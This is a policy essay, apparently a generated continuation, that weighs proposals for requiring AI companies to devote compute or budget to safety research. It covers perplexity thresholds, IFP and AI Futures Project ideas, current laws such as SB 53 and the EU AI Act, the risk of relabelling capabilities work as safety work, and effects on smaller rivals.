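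According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested a simpler measurement, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to guess among ten equally likely words. A regulator could require stronger safeguards each time the figure fell below a certain level. However, OpenAI's measure uses base models, which have not had the later training that makes them good at acting as agents. Two systems built on the same base model could therefore have equal scores but differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

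The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that the government set thresholds by specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move chips and staff from that research either to safety or to spreading existing AI more widely. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under this system than it does today.

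This avoids restricting companies before there is evidence of danger, so people who think the risk is small can accept it more easily. But a company could respond just by selling more of its existing services, without spending anything extra on safety. The approach also relies on the government being able to tell when a threshold has been crossed. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI, the American testing centre, at least $84 million a year for work of this kind, about eight times its reported early budget.

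### What the law requires now

No law in force appears to require AI companies to spend a minimum amount of money or compute on safety. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks. Complying with these laws costs money, but companies may do it as cheaply as they can. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also concerns safety plans and incident reports.

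The next laws are more likely to require disclosure than spending. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute figures in their SB 53 frameworks at first, and later in financial reports, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

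### Whether companies would just relabel their research

A quota rewards a company for labeling more of its work as safety. This problem is worst for a minimum share of the budget, because a manager can rename a team in an afternoon and outsiders can't see what its members do. A company could meet a one-third minimum by renaming teams, without becoming any safer.

The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of all research that counts toward the minimum, with a few exceptions. A company could still use the compute reserved for safety to improve its models, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every rival. The auditor would mainly check that the work had been published, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

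Publication has drawbacks too. Researchers may avoid testing their ideas on their company's best models if they would have to reveal how those models work, which would make the safety research less useful. The AI Futures Project proposes letting them ask an auditor for permission to keep particular details secret. Some research on dangerous capabilities shouldn't be published, because it could help an attacker.

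Dean and Larsen's random sample would catch some of the rest. If a tenth of the compute that a company reported as non-capabilities were mislabelled, 30 projects sampled in proportion to compute would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. But the company writes the descriptions, so a reader would still have to recognise a capabilities project from a flattering summary.

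Some rules avoid the problem by not distinguishing safety from capabilities. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for R&D. Under such a cap, companies would gain nothing by relabelling capabilities research as safety research, but safety researchers would have to compete for a smaller pool of chips. Gan notes that the economist Chad Jones has raised the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. If the money went to outsiders, companies couldn't spend it on themselves.

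The risk of relabelling is therefore a good argument against a simple spending quota, but a much weaker one against a minimum that counts only published work. Starting the minimum at 5% also limits the damage if the rule fails.

### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. It is reasonable to suspect that motive here, since the chief executive of a leading company is among those asking for new laws. Logging every job and paying auditors involves fixed costs that would be minor for Anthropic but that a start-up might struggle to meet.

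The 70% minimum for customers would be worse for newcomers. A start-up still building its first model has no customers, so it couldn't legally use most of its chips. Established companies could meet the rule by serving their existing customers. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by applying the rules only to companies above a certain size or close to the frontier. Dean and Larsen also discuss limiting their scheme to frontier companies.

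If smaller companies were exempt, slowing the leaders would probably help their competitors. A smaller company could keep improving its models while the largest ones were under a cap, and it could use the safety research they had to publish. People who want the United States to stay ahead of China worry about the same effect. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely, so the exemption would have to end before a rival became as dangerous as the leaders.

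Compute rules also give officials less room for favoritism than risk assessments do. Everyone can see, at least roughly, whether a company has used 25% of its chips for safety, whereas an assessor who dislikes a company can rate it as more dangerous without having to prove it. IFP's criteria for good policy include avoiding rules that are likely to be misused and not putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. A common minimum does fairly well on the second criterion, because the companies that now do the least for safety would have to add the most.
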